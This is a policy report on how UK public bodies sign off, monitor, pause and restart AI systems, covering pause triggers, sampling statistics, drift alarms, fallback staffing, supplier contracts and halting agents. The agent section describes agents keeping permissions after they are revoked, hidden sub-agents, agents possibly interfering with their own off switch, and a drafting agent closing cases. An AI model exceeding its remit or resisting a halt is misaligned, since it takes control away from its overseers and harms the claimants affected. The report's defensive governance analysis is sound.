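Under the UK Government's advice on AI governance, a public body can check the team's work internally by setting up an AI governance board or adding AI experts to an existing board. It can also set up an ethics committee if its circumstances call for one. The members of these groups work for the same organisation as the SRO, however, and may share its interest in a successful launch.

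NISTA arranges a more independent check for high-risk government projects. It explains the process in NISTA's *Undertaking Project and Programme Assurance Reviews*, a briefing note for reviewers, and NISTA has written a matching note for SROs. The reviewers, most of them civil servants from a trained pool, read the project's documents and interview the people involved. They then rate the project:

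- Green means that it is ready for the next stage.
- Amber means that it can proceed if it meets conditions by set dates.
- Red means that it should not proceed until it has dealt with its major problems and somebody has confirmed that it is still viable.

The reviewers can recommend stopping the project but have no authority to stop it. NISTA calls their role "purely advisory". The SRO receives the report and is responsible for acting on its recommendations.

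A Red rating still puts pressure on an SRO. The SRO can correct factual errors in the draft but cannot negotiate the rating, and officials report every Red to the accounting officer, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office. The reporting helps an SRO who wants to halt a project despite resistance from colleagues, because the accounting officer is certain to hear about the problem. It also makes it harder for an SRO to press ahead quietly. The reviewers should discuss a follow-up review with the SRO, normally within 8 to 10 weeks.

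These reviews are a limited safeguard for AI. NISTA needs at least 12 weeks' notice to assemble a team, so a review cannot help with a sudden failure. NISTA also advises reviewers not to go too far into the detail, and the ratings measure whether a project will deliver on time, on budget and to the right quality. A well-run project could earn a Green even if its model makes more mistakes about one ethnic group than another, unless someone had asked the reviewers to check for this. Most AI tools are also too small for a NISTA review, although departments can use the same method for their own reviews.

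### How sign-off fails

The simplest failure is an SRO signing off on someone's word alone. CDDO offers a scale from 1 to 4 for judging a team's answers. "We have tested this" scores 1. An answer scores 3 if it links the test results to particular risks and the controls for them. To score 4, it must also name who owns each control and explain how the team will learn from what happens. An SRO could apply the scale to the accountability structure too. "The service owner can switch it off" would score 1, while a dated record of the service owner doing so in a rehearsal would score much higher.

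Sign-off can also fail when a system has too many owners. The table of roles lists one accountable person for each of its eight areas, six people in all. Suppose the repairs tool ranks requests from one estate too low because the council's old records left out many of that estate's complaints. The data lead is accountable for the records, the principal technologist for the evaluation that missed the gap, and the service owner for the live incident. Each could reasonably wait for one of the others to act. The SRO's signature is meant to prevent this, but it does so only if the document specifies who decides when a problem crosses several areas.

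Some AI never reaches an SRO because it arrives inside software that staff already use. Northern Ireland's Department for Infrastructure gave all its staff Microsoft Copilot Chat and provided a more advanced version to 109 of them, according to the minister's answer in Patsy McGlone's *AQW 45093/22-27* (2026). Somebody in the department could have signed off those decisions. But the minister added that the search engines officials use, such as Google and Bing, have AI features "as standard". Staff could start using those features without the department launching them. The department holds no information on how individuals use AI and relies on its ordinary process for reviewing and approving written work.

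That process may be adequate for a briefing note that a manager reads closely before it goes out. It is much weaker where staff use an AI summary to decide which case to open first, because the summary might never appear in anything a manager approves. A public body can cover these tools by naming an SRO for all office software and requiring a new decision whenever a supplier adds an AI feature that could affect how staff treat people. If the body cannot disable a feature, it can only set a rule about what staff may use it for.

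### Registers of AI systems

A department also needs to know which AI systems it has before it can check that each has an SRO. Government departments and their arm's length bodies have had to comply with the ATRS since February 2024, according to the minister Ian Murray's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). Two years later, when asked whether the government kept a register of AI systems, Murray pointed to the ATRS and described a "phased mandatory rollout" with more records still to come, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

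The ATRS is also narrower than a full register. It is meant to provide transparency to outsiders and covers tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public, so an internal drafting assistant could fall outside it. CDDO recommends that departments or the government as a whole have a separate model registry that records each model's version, origin, owner, risk tier and exit plan, but does not describe one as already in place.

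Parliamentary answers from late 2026 suggest that no central record of this kind was in use. The Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked individual departments whether they used open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) from developers based in China, and each answered for itself. The DWP replied in UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) that it does not use them. The Foreign Office replied more narrowly in UK Parliament's *China* (2026) that it does not make such models available to staff on its cloud platforms, which leaves open whether a supplier's product contains one.

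A central record of AI systems would help officials halt them as well as improve transparency. If researchers found a serious flaw in a widely used model, officials would need to know within hours which services depended on it and who could switch each one off. Without a central record, they would have to ask every department, and some departments would have to ask their suppliers. An SRO can shorten that search by recording the model, its version and its supplier next to the name of the person who can halt the system.

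## Which failures should trigger a pause

A trigger is a measured result or an unmet requirement that calls for a decision to pause. An SRO can usually confirm an unmet requirement, such as an incomplete DPIA, by checking the file. Measured performance is harder to judge because the SRO sees only the sample of cases that staff have checked, and the system may perform better or worse in that sample than it does overall.

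### Unmet requirements

Several launch commitments in CDDO's governance model, such as a named SRO and a log of decisions, still apply once a service is live. The service should also pause if its ATRS record is missing or out of date (in R2 and above), or if the DPIA or equality impact assessment found a problem rated above "low" that nobody has fixed.

Not all of these requirements are legally binding. The DPIA is a legal duty, but ATRS records are required by government policy, and only for central departments and some arm's length bodies. The UK Government's Playbook encourages other bodies to publish them. The rules about the SRO and the log are good management practice, so a department that has not adopted the model could run a system without either and not break the law.

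Unmet requirements are easy to check and hard to dispute, but they are weak evidence of whether a system is harming anyone. A tool that summarises meetings could work perfectly while its ATRS record is a year old. Pausing it would disrupt staff over a record that someone could correct in an afternoon. It makes more sense to set a deadline for the correction, as CDDO does for handovers between SROs, and pause the tool only if the team misses it. There should be no grace period for a missing DPIA, because a body that has begun high-risk processing without one is already breaking the law.

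### Performance floors

CDDO sets minimum figures for four measures, and they become stricter as the risk rises.

| Measure | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results on test cases | At least 70% | At least 85% | At least 92% | At least 95% |
| Largest accuracy gap between protected groups | 15 points | 10 points | 5 points | 3 points |
| Unsupported claims in answers | At most 10% | At most 5% | At most 2% | At most 1% |
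| Unsafe or out-of-scope requests correctly refused | At least 80% | At least 90% | At least 95% | At least 98% |

A service must pause if it falls below its lower threshold, and must fix its problems if it is in the "amber band" above that threshold. It may run normally above the amber band. But CDDO gives only one figure for each measure and tier, so departments have to work out the limits of the amber band themselves. They may choose stricter figures than CDDO's, but need approval from the AI governance board to use looser ones.

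Other official guidance has no equivalent numbers. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* recommends that teams define acceptable limits for performance and regularly review the "incident thresholds" at which they would bypass or deactivate a system. It leaves the figures to each department and describes defining an appetite for risk as the hardest part of the exercise. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), a testing framework from a cross-government community of software testers, also has each team set its own targets at the start of a project. An SRO who halts a tool for scoring below 92% may therefore have to explain whose rule that was, which is a good reason for the programme board to adopt the figure before launch.

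A floor also needs a starting point for comparison. Suppose a tool was 97% accurate when it went live and is now at 93%. It still clears the R3 floor, but its error rate has more than doubled. Chakraborty (2026), in *Beyond the Questionnaire*, proposes that departments measure what is normal in the first weeks of live use and set their alert levels from that. In an example about a tool that routes letters to caseworkers, the department records accuracy, the time each letter takes to reach someone and any differences between groups, then defines when to escalate a departure from those figures to the SRO. Chakraborty has not yet evaluated the proposal in practice, but it would catch a decline that a fixed floor misses.

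### The other pause triggers

CDDO also lists a trigger for each of nine categories of risk, and has separate rules for a change of model by the supplier.

| Area | What triggers a pause |
|---|---|
| Cost | Spending runs at more than 1.5 times the business case |
| Law | Nobody has fixed a DPIA or equality finding rated above "low" |
| Transparency | The ATRS record is missing or out of date (R2 and above) |
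| Fairness | The gap between groups widens over two monitoring cycles |
| Accountability | The SRO changes with no handover within ten working days |
| Redress | The service misses its redress standard in more than 5% of cases |
| Reliability | A drift alert lasts for more than one cycle without action |
| Security | A top-severity incident, or a publicly listed vulnerability affecting the model |
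| People and environment | A safeguarding incident, or a breach of the sustainability budget |
| Supplier changes the model | R3: pause and revalidate. R4: halt until the SRO signs off |

Some of these triggers would work badly as written. A gap between groups that stays at eight points would not set off the fairness trigger, because it never widens, even though it breaches the R3 floor. The reliability trigger lapses once the team takes "action", however slight. The security trigger sets no minimum severity for a listed vulnerability, and software vulnerabilities are common and often minor, so a department that followed it literally could pause services often. CDDO also does not define the length of a monitoring cycle, so two cycles could mean two days or six months.

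The rule on suppliers is the most demanding. A supplier can replace the model behind a service without the department doing anything, and the department's test results then describe a model it no longer uses. The service is then under a "presumption to pause" until the department has repeated the tests and is satisfied with the results. Nobody has to show that the new model is worse. CDDO states the presumption for all services, but its detailed rules require only a message to the owner in R1 and fresh tests for errors and bias in R2. The presumption therefore seems to matter mainly in R3 and R4.

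This rule works only if the department knows about the change. CDDO guidance bans "silent updates", but the ban does not bind a supplier unless the contract includes it. A department can protect itself by running the same set of test cases every day and investigating if the answers suddenly change.

### A worked example

Suppose a department uses an AI tool to sort benefit claims by urgency. The tool is in R3, so it must be right in at least 92% of cases, and its accuracy must not differ between groups by more than 5 percentage points. Each month staff check 400 cases by hand. This month the tool got 364 of them right, or 91%. It was right in 279 of 300 cases from group A (93%) and 85 of 100 from group B (85%), a gap of 8 points.

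Both results breach the floors, but neither proves that the tool is in breach. The margin of error for a proportion *p* in a sample of *n* cases is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 2.8 points here. The 95% interval, roughly the range of true accuracies that fit the sample, runs from about 88% to 94% and includes 92%. The margin for the gap combines the uncertainty of both groups and is 1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07/300 + 0.85 × 0.15/100), or 7.6 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from roughly 0 to 16 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from group B, because staff checked only 100 of its cases.

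Larger samples would help, though by different amounts:

- **Accuracy:** if the tool kept scoring 91%, staff would have to check about 3,200 cases before the whole interval fell below 92%.
- **The gap:** if it stayed at 8 points, about 825 cases from each group would put the whole interval above 5 points. Staff have already checked 400, so they would need about 1,250 more, mostly from group B.
- **A borderline tool:** if the true accuracy were 91.9%, it would take nearly 290,000 checks to distinguish it from 92%.

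The SRO should therefore ask for more cases from group B before asking for a larger sample overall. If staff kept sampling three cases from group A for every one from group B, they would need about 2,550 cases in total to determine whether the gap is real, instead of 1,650.

### Who has to prove what

With only 400 cases, the decision depends heavily on the burden of proof. A department could pause the tool whenever its score falls below 92%. It could require proof that the tool is good enough, and pause unless the whole interval is above 92%. Or it could require proof that the tool falls short, and pause only if the whole interval is below 92%. The table below gives the chance of a pause under each rule after one monthly check.

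| Rule | Pause if the number right out of 400 is | Chance of pausing a tool that is really 93% accurate | Chance of pausing a tool that is really 91% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score below the floor | 367 or fewer | 19% | 72% |
| Pause unless shown safe | 377 or fewer | 86% | 99% |
| Pause only if shown unsafe | 355 or fewer | Under 1% | 7% |

The example tool, with 364 right, would pause under either of the top two rules and keep running under the bottom one. None of the rules distinguishes the two tools well. Demanding proof of safety would halt a compliant tool most of the time, while demanding proof of failure would leave a substandard tool running for many months. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) also identifies the first problem, noting that a monitor of this sort can switch to the fallback even when the risk is acceptable, just because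 its estimate is imprecise.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues for making this choice openly. It proposes that an organisation decide in advance how large a drop in performance it will tolerate, then test whether the actual drop exceeds that limit, with known rates of false alarms and missed failures. The paper is about medical AI, and it cites a review which found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for surveillance after deployment. A public body could apply the same method to benefits. CDDO asks for a confidence interval alongside the accuracy figure only in R4, but the triage example suggests that R3 needs one too.

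### The cost of waiting two cycles

The department could reduce false alarms by pausing only after two scores in a row below 92%. The chance of wrongly pausing the 93% tool would then fall from 19% to about 4% for any two consecutive checks. The chance of catching the 91% tool would also fall, from 72% to about 52%.

Waiting also harms claimants. Suppose the tool sorts 2,000 claims a week, 500 of them from group B, and caseworkers sorting by hand would match the tool's accuracy on group A but sort 90% of group B's claims correctly. At 85% accuracy on group B, the tool misplaces 25 more of that group's claims each week than the caseworkers would. If a monitoring cycle lasts a month, waiting two more cycles means about 200 extra misplaced claims.

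The delay might not settle the question. If the next two months brought identical results, the department would have 1,200 checked cases, but the interval for the gap would run from about 4 to 12 points, which still includes 5, and the interval for accuracy would still include 92%. Shorter cycles would limit the harm but make each result less reliable. With 100 checks a week, only about 25 would come from group B, and the margin of error on that group's accuracy would be 14 points.

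Checking more cases immediately is better than waiting. The 1,250 extra cases that would confirm or rule out an eight-point gap could come from claims the tool has already sorted. Checking them at ten minutes each would take about 210 hours, or a week's work for six people.

### False alarms and missed failures

The example assumes that staff can find out whether the tool was right. Dolin and colleagues point out that this often happens late or never, because somebody has to establish the correct result for each case. A department may not learn that the tool misjudged a benefit claim until an appeal succeeds months later. Many monitoring systems therefore rely on indirect signs, such as drift in the incoming data or the proportion of the tool's decisions that staff override.

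Drift alarms can go off when nothing has changed. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) used census data on income to simulate 30 days of monitoring, drawing each day's cases from the same population so that any alarm was false. The population stability index, a widely used measure, produced false alarms on all 30 days with 50 cases a day and on 29 days with 100. With 200 cases a day, it produced false alarms on an average of 1.6 days, and with 300 or more it produced none. A small council might handle only 50 requests a day. If it adopted CDDO's rule on drift alerts using this measure and checked for drift daily, false alarms could pause its tool in the first week and keep it from returning to normal service.

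An alarm that rarely goes off may also miss real problems. Another method in Singh's experiment, maximum mean discrepancy, hardly ever raised a false alarm, but with its default settings it also missed nearly all the real changes, including a 20-year shift in people's ages. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the spread of values in two samples, did best. It averaged less than half a day of false alarms a month and detected up to 90% of drift days for the largest changes. These results come from one dataset with one altered variable, so the same test may not do best on a department's own data. A department can easily check its chosen alarm by running it on old cases from a period when nothing went wrong and counting the false alarms.

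Input alarms also do not detect changes in policy. If Parliament changes who qualifies for urgent help, the same claims keep arriving but the right answers are different. The data has not drifted, so no alarm goes off while the tool applies the old rules. Any policy change that affects the right answers should therefore trigger a new test of the tool, whatever the dashboard shows.

Average accuracy can hide a failure too. A tool that was right for 99% of group A and 71% of group B would still score 92% overall if group A made up three-quarters of the cases. But checking more groups produces more false alarms. Suppose a tool is 91% accurate for everyone and staff check 100 people from each of five groups. The largest gap between groups in the sample will exceed 5 points more often than not, just by chance. An SRO should respond to such a gap by having staff check a larger sample from the groups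 concerned, rather than by halting the deployment immediately or ignoring the gap.

Better statistics can limit false alarms, but they also delay detection. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that keeps the chance of a false alarm below a chosen level, however often someone checks the results. An ordinary 95% interval lacks this property, so a team that checks it every week and acts on the first bad result will raise more false alarms than it expects.

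The researchers tested their monitor on a small language model that answered questions, with one human-checked case and 15 unchecked cases at each step. A second AI model estimated the answers to the unchecked cases, and the monitor used the human-checked cases to correct for that model's mistakes. The researchers introduced harder questions at step 200, and the tested model's average error passed the permitted limit at step 280. The new monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for an older method that used only the human-checked cases. Part of the delay came from both methods tracking the average error since monitoring began, so a long good record dilutes a recent failure. In a separate test with images, a monitor that used no human-checked cases failed to raise the alarm before the test ended.

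For an SRO, human checks are worth paying for. Zhang and colleagues' method raised the alarm sooner by making better use of a few checked cases, but it still needed those cases. A department that relies entirely on automatic signals may save the cost of the checks but lose its best chance of noticing a real failure.

### A rule for discretionary cases

Sometimes the evidence remains unclear and the SRO has to decide before more arrives. A simple rule is to pause when:

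**probability of a breach × weekly harm of running in breach > weekly cost of pausing**

When deciding whether to pause a tool, the Senior Responsible Officer should count only the harm that a pause would prevent. If caseworkers would make the same mistakes as the tool, switching it off would not prevent them.

In the triage example, the probability that the true gap exceeds 5 points is about 78% if the SRO had no reason before the check to expect one value over another. A record of good results would lower that probability. The tool misplaces 25 more claims a week than caseworkers would. If each misplaced claim costs £400 in hardship for the claimant and staff time to correct it, the extra errors cost £10,000 a week. Sorting 2,000 claims by hand at six minutes each takes 200 hours, which costs £6,000 at £30 an hour.

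The expected harm is 0.78 × £10,000 = £7,800 a week. This is more than £6,000, so the SRO should pause the tool. The answer would change if a misplaced claim cost less than about £310 or the probability of a breach fell below 60%. It would also change if the department did not have 200 hours of staff time available, because claims would then pile up and the pause would cause hardship.

The rule counts a tool with a gap of 4.9 points as harmless, which biases it slightly towards keeping a tool running. It also depends on someone putting a value on hardship, and an SRO who wants to avoid a pause could choose a low one. Writing down the figures before launch makes this harder.

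An SRO could take some of the figures from the *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, but they are too coarse for a close decision. The toolkit puts a 78% probability in its "likely" band, which covers 50% to 80%. In the example, the bottom of that band gives an expected harm of £5,000, which favours keeping the tool on, and the top gives £8,000, which favours a pause. The toolkit also rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two ratings. On that scale, a 90% chance of losing £30,000 and a 10% chance of losing £2 million both score 10, although the expected losses are £27,000 and £200,000.

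The toolkit's impact scale rates more than 24 hours of operational downtime as "catastrophic", the same level as a financial loss above £1 million. A team that counted a pause as downtime would therefore give the highest possible score to any pause longer than a day, and would almost always conclude that it was safer to leave the tool running. Because the service continues during a pause, the team should instead score the impact of using the fallback.

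None of this applies to legal requirements. Under the UK Government's Playbook, a public body's use of AI must be lawful, and officials have no power to weigh that duty against the cost of a pause. A department cannot justify skipping a DPIA by showing that doing so would save £6,000 a week. If the SRO is unsure whether the law requires something, they should ask a lawyer rather than calculate an expected cost. CDDO's five-point limit on the gap between groups is also not a legal limit, so a tool that meets it could still discriminate unlawfully.

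### Automatic triggers or judgement

CDDO wants the decision on when to stop to be "explicit, not judgemental". It says vague standards put departments off using AI because nobody knows what is good enough. A stronger argument for automatic triggers is that the person who would otherwise decide has an interest in the result. An SRO who approved the launch and answers for the savings may be inclined to treat an ambiguous 91% as a pass. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* recommends that people outside the project team carry out tests, partly to counter groupthink and the temptation to continue because of what the project has already cost.

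Automatic triggers can also help an SRO who can recommend a pause but not order one. If the programme board agrees before launch that the tool will be switched off when a monitored measure reaches a set level, nobody has to convene the board on the day. This also protects the service owner, who switches the tool off to carry out a decision the board has already made.

The main objection is that an automatic rule is only as reliable as the measurement behind it. If a team checked 400 cases a month and paused the tool whenever it scored below 92%, a tool that was really 93% accurate would have about a 92% chance of being wrongly paused at least once in a year. Singh notes that engineers who receive too many false alarms start to ignore them or turn them off. Teams could also avoid pauses by checking easier cases or putting the tool in a lower risk tier.

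There is also little evidence that monitoring tools work in live services. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. Only nine of those evaluated it in live use, and 45 offered no formal evaluation, most of them websites for commercial products. The review also found that software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do most of the investigating. An automatic halt would act on an alert before anyone had investigated it. This objection is serious if a drift alarm triggers the halt, but weaker if the trigger is errors that staff have confirmed.

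Judgement lets the SRO respond to problems nobody thought to measure. A caseworker may notice that the tool keeps putting claims from one homeless hostel at the bottom of the list. There may be too few of these claims to change any figure on the dashboard, but the SRO can still act on the caseworker's report. The SRO can also see when a halt would do more harm than the fault, for example in the week before Christmas with half the caseworkers on leave.

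An SRO relying on judgement can nearly always find a reason to wait for one more month of data, and outsiders cannot tell patience from reluctance unless the SRO writes the reason down. For fairness, Boban's framework calls for someone to deliberately sign off any difference between groups that remains after testing, and to give a rationale. The same could apply to every missed floor.

The best arrangement probably depends on how certain the facts are. A missing DPIA, a top-severity security breach or a supplier's change to the model in R3 or R4 can halt a system automatically, because each can be established without sampling. A missed performance floor should instead pause the tool after, say, five working days, unless the SRO records a reason to keep it running, with the figures behind it. In the triage example, five working days is just long enough for six people to check another 1,250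 claims.

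## How a live system is paused, replaced and restarted

Pausing a live AI system requires an order, a working off switch and another way of delivering the service. Officials also have to decide what to do about cases the system has already handled and what evidence they need before switching it back on. Most of this has to be in place before anything goes wrong, because a department cannot train caseworkers or renegotiate a contract at short notice.

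### From the order to the off switch

Under CDDO's division of duties, the service owner would normally order an urgent pause and an on-call engineer would carry it out. The SRO can order a less urgent pause, or ask the programme board for one if the appointment letter only lets the SRO recommend it.

An order to pause a system has to specify which functions to stop. If a housing manager tells an engineer to "turn off the repairs tool", the engineer might hide the rankings from staff while the tool keeps sending jobs to contractors. A better order states the function to stop, the cases affected and the time the stop takes effect. The engineer then submits a test request and confirms that no ranking comes back.

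Frontline staff need to hear about a pause at once because they have to change how they work. The SRO and the supplier also need to know at once, as does the call centre, which will hear from people whose cases are late. The service owner should record who gave the order, when and why, which version was running and which cases it had started but not finished. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* suggests three figures for managers to judge whether their safeguards work: the time to pause, the time to fix and the number of affected cases. A team can measure the time to pause in a rehearsal.

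### Four ways to switch off

| Method | What it does | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the feature | Stops the AI but leaves the rest of the software running | The product has no separate switch, or another system still uses the AI's results |
| Withdraw access | Removes a permission that staff or the system need | The system checks permissions only when it starts, or staff still have earlier results |
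| Revert to an earlier version | Replaces the faulty version | Nobody kept the old version, or it has the same fault |
| Limit to low-risk cases | Keeps the AI on simple work and gives the rest to staff | The faulty model decides which cases are low-risk |

An AI agent can keep its access after an engineer appears to have withdrawn it. Six cyber security agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warn in their joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (May 2026), that some systems check permissions once, at start-up, and then rely on the stored answer. Removing a permission from such a system could have no effect until it restarts.

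An earlier version is useful only if the team can restore everything that shaped its results. CDDO distinguishes between changes to the instructions, the training, the model version, the supplier's model and the documents the system draws on. A team that kept only the old model might run it with new instructions and documents, a combination nobody has tested.

CDDO's rules on changes have no exemption for an emergency rollback. In the highest risk tier, a change to a system's instructions must respect any change freeze, a period when nobody may alter the system. A department that followed the rules literally might be unable to undo a bad change during a freeze. It could avoid this by approving the earlier version in advance as its emergency option.

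Limiting the system to low-risk cases disrupts the service least. A benefits department might let its tool keep sorting routine renewals while caseworkers sort new claims. The department should choose which cases the tool handles by a fixed rule, such as the type of claim, rather than by the tool's own estimate of risk.

The hardest AI systems to pause are those built into a supplier's product. Suppose a council's case management software starts to show an AI summary at the top of each file. Turning off the software would also cut off access to the files. The council could ask the supplier to disable the summaries, but the supplier may run one version for all its customers. Staff would then have to ignore summaries they see all day, which is barely a pause. A buyer has the most influence before signing the contract, when it can ask the supplier to demonstrate the product with the AI switched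 off.

### Keeping the service going

A public body with a legal duty to provide a service still has that duty while its AI is off. CDDO expects teams to define routes through the service that work without AI, including offline ones, and to test this fallback before real users depend on the system. The fallback needs enough staff, current forms and instructions, and access to the original documents as well as the AI's version of them.

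The most likely gap is probably a shortage of staff. The business case for an AI tool often depends on saving staff time, and once those posts have gone, nobody is left to carry out the fallback plan. Skills can fade too. The Government of Canada warns that employees who hand decisions to AI become less practised and slower to notice mistakes. It recommends that experts occasionally do the AI's tasks by hand and compare the results. In the benefits example, the monthly check of 400 claims could serve this purpose if caseworkers took turns and did not see the tool's answer first.

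Some departments might plan to use another AI model as the fallback. A second model protects against a fault in the first, but not necessarily against the loss of a supplier. In early 2026 the US government ordered all federal agencies to stop using technology from the AI company Anthropic after a dispute between the company and the Department of Defense, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. An agency whose main and fallback models both came from Anthropic would have lost both.

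### How fast a backlog grows

Suppose a council receives 500 applications a week and has eight weeks by law to decide each one. Its 25 officers keep up when an AI tool drafts the assessments, but without it each officer can decide only 12 a week, or 300 in total. The council has 1,000 undecided applications when it pauses the tool, and officers decide applications in the order they arrive.

The queue then grows by 200 a week. The council misses its first deadline when the oldest application has waited eight weeks, which is when the queue holds eight weeks' arrivals, or 4,000 applications. The time this takes is:

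**weeks until a missed deadline = (weekly arrivals × deadline in weeks − cases in hand) ÷ (weekly arrivals − weekly decisions)**

For the council, this is (500 × 8 − 1,000) ÷ (500 − 300) = 15 weeks. The answer depends heavily on how many applications the officers can decide.

| Decisions a week during the pause | Weekly growth of the queue | New applications will be late from | First missed deadline |
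|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | Week 22 | Week 30 |
| 300 | 200 | Week 7 | Week 15 |
| 200 | 300 | Week 2 | Week 10 |

The council would see no late decisions for 15 weeks, but by week 7 the queue would hold 2,400 applications, eight weeks' work for the officers. Every application that arrived after that would miss its deadline unless the council added staff or restarted the tool. The council would need 17 more officers just to stop the queue growing. If the tool could safely continue with simple cases, so that the council decided 400 a week, the first missed deadline would move from week 15 to week 30.

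Clearing the backlog takes even longer. If officers can decide 600 a week once the tool is back, the queue shrinks by only 100 a week. After a 15-week pause, the queue would take another 30 weeks to return to 1,000.

### Contract terms that make a pause possible

A public body can tell its own staff to stop using a tool regardless of the contract. But it may need contractual rights to make the supplier switch something off, keep an old version available, hand over records or accept less money.

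In March 2026, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, drafted an explicit right for the government to suspend use of an AI system "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed" (*Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). GSA replaced the draft in June with a narrower one, published as a proposal for comment rather than a binding rule. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)*, for buying AI as a cloud service, includes a "circuit breaker" clause for intervening in an AI system or disengaging it. The agency also offers shorter model clauses, which the law firm Mallesons notes are optional.

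*Governance of AI in the Public Sector*, a guide by the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, recommends that British buyers have a right to suspend a system that shows unacceptable bias. It also recommends agreeing in advance how large a difference between groups will trigger a review. Otherwise, the supplier and the buyer may disagree about what is "unacceptable" while the system keeps running.

A right to end the contract is a poor substitute for a right to suspend the system. Under GSA's June draft, the government must give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before it can terminate for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). This is fair to suppliers but too slow when a tool is already misjudging claims.

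The June draft would also require contractors to give at least 30 days' notice before replacing a model, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). Once they identify a change that may increase bias, make answers less truthful or raise safety concerns, they would have seven days to report it. A tool that sorts 2,000 claims a week could sort another 2,000 in that time, so the buyer of a high-risk system should ask for notice within a day.

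Advance notice is more useful if the buyer can compare the old and new models. The March draft required suppliers to make a "reasonable effort" to offer both side by side for 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. A buyer whose tests take longer should negotiate a longer overlap.

Both of GSA's drafts require suppliers to keep logs for 90 days after a security incident. However, a gradual loss of accuracy is not a security incident, and a department might not discover it for six months. Buyers should require suppliers to hand over logs on request and to keep them for at least as long as people can challenge the system's decisions.

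Buyers can easily overlook payment during a suspension. The Australian template releases the buyer from paying for any period when a security incident prevents it from using the service, but this would not cover a pause for bias. GSA's March draft sets no rule on payment during a suspension. A sensible contract would stop payment when the supplier is at fault for the pause and continue it when the buyer's data or settings caused it. Without such a term, an SRO may have to pay for both the idle tool and the extra caseworkers.

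The Australian model clauses can apply to software with integrated AI, according to *Legal update no. 327* from AGS, the Australian government's legal service. But GSA's June draft excludes language models embedded in common commercial products such as word processors, so it would not cover some of the AI that is hardest to switch off.

### Halting an AI agent

An AI agent takes actions, such as updating records or sending emails, instead of only producing text or scores. Suppose an agent handles a benefit claimant's change of address. It updates the claim, recalculates the award, notifies the council's housing team and writes to the claimant. If an engineer stops the agent just after it recalculates the award, the claimant receives a different amount with no explanation, and the housing team still has the old address.

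The NCSC published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026 and is preparing formal guidance to replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner reported in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately. This may mean stopping the agent and also cutting its network access and its connection to the AI model.

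Each of those cuts leaves something running. Without the model, an agent cannot choose new steps, but other software may still carry out instructions it has already received. Agents can also create sub-agents for parts of a task, and the six agencies warn that operators may not see all of them. The engineer therefore needs a current list of every agent and the passwords and keys it uses. The Government of Canada also wants the off switch outside the agent, so that a malfunctioning agent cannot interfere with it.

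An immediate halt makes sense if the agent is doing harm, for example by making wrong payments. If its drafts are merely poor, staff can stop giving it new cases and let it finish the ones it has started, which leaves much less to repair.

After an immediate halt, staff must find the unfinished cases and either complete the remaining steps or undo the earlier ones. They can do this reliably only if the agent's actions are recorded in a log that the agent cannot alter, which both the Government of Canada and the six agencies recommend. Staff cannot undo some actions, such as sending a letter. The Government of Canada advises human approval for these, and a legal review of whether an agent is suitable at all.

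Australia's Digital Transformation Agency recommends being able to restore the "last known safe state". This is simpler for one system than for several. If the benefits department restored Monday's records while the housing team kept Tuesday's, their records would not match, and the department would lose legitimate changes staff had made since then. Correcting cases one by one is slower but often safer.

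The Government of Canada gives an example of an agent that should only draft replies to the public. During a surge in demand, it starts closing cases because some actions in the case software close a case automatically. In a safer version, the agent pauses itself and alerts the team when it triggers a closure, and staff reopen the cases using a method they have already tested. The fault comes from how the agent and the case software interact, so a team that tested the agent on its own could easily miss it.

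The six agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the change-of-address agent. The Government of Canada is more permissive and suggests that agents could check applications for completeness while public servants make the final decisions. Departments that go further can, as the NCSC suggests, run agents only during office hours at first, when someone is there to stop them.

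### Decisions already made

A pause prevents new errors, but decisions already made stay in force. The department first has to work out when the fault began. If the supplier changed the model, the date should be in the logs. If accuracy declined gradually, the safest starting point is the last test the tool clearly passed.

The review should include decisions that a person approved, because an official's signature does not prove that anyone caught the error. Trowers & Hamlins warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without enough scrutiny. The people who recheck a case should decide it afresh, without seeing what the AI recommended.

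Rechecking also takes staff away from the backlog. Suppose the council's tool was faulty for ten weeks and influenced 5,000 decisions. At 20 minutes each, rechecking them all would take nearly 1,700 hours. Officers spend about three hours on each new application, so they would decide around 560 fewer and would miss their first deadline almost three weeks sooner.

Officers could start with the people the fault hurt most. If 1,000 of the decisions were refusals, rechecking those first would bring the missed deadline forward by only about half a week. Officers could then check a random sample of 300 from the other 4,000. If they found no errors, the council could be 95% confident that fewer than about 40 of the 4,000 (1%) were wrong. If they found several errors, the council should review the rest.

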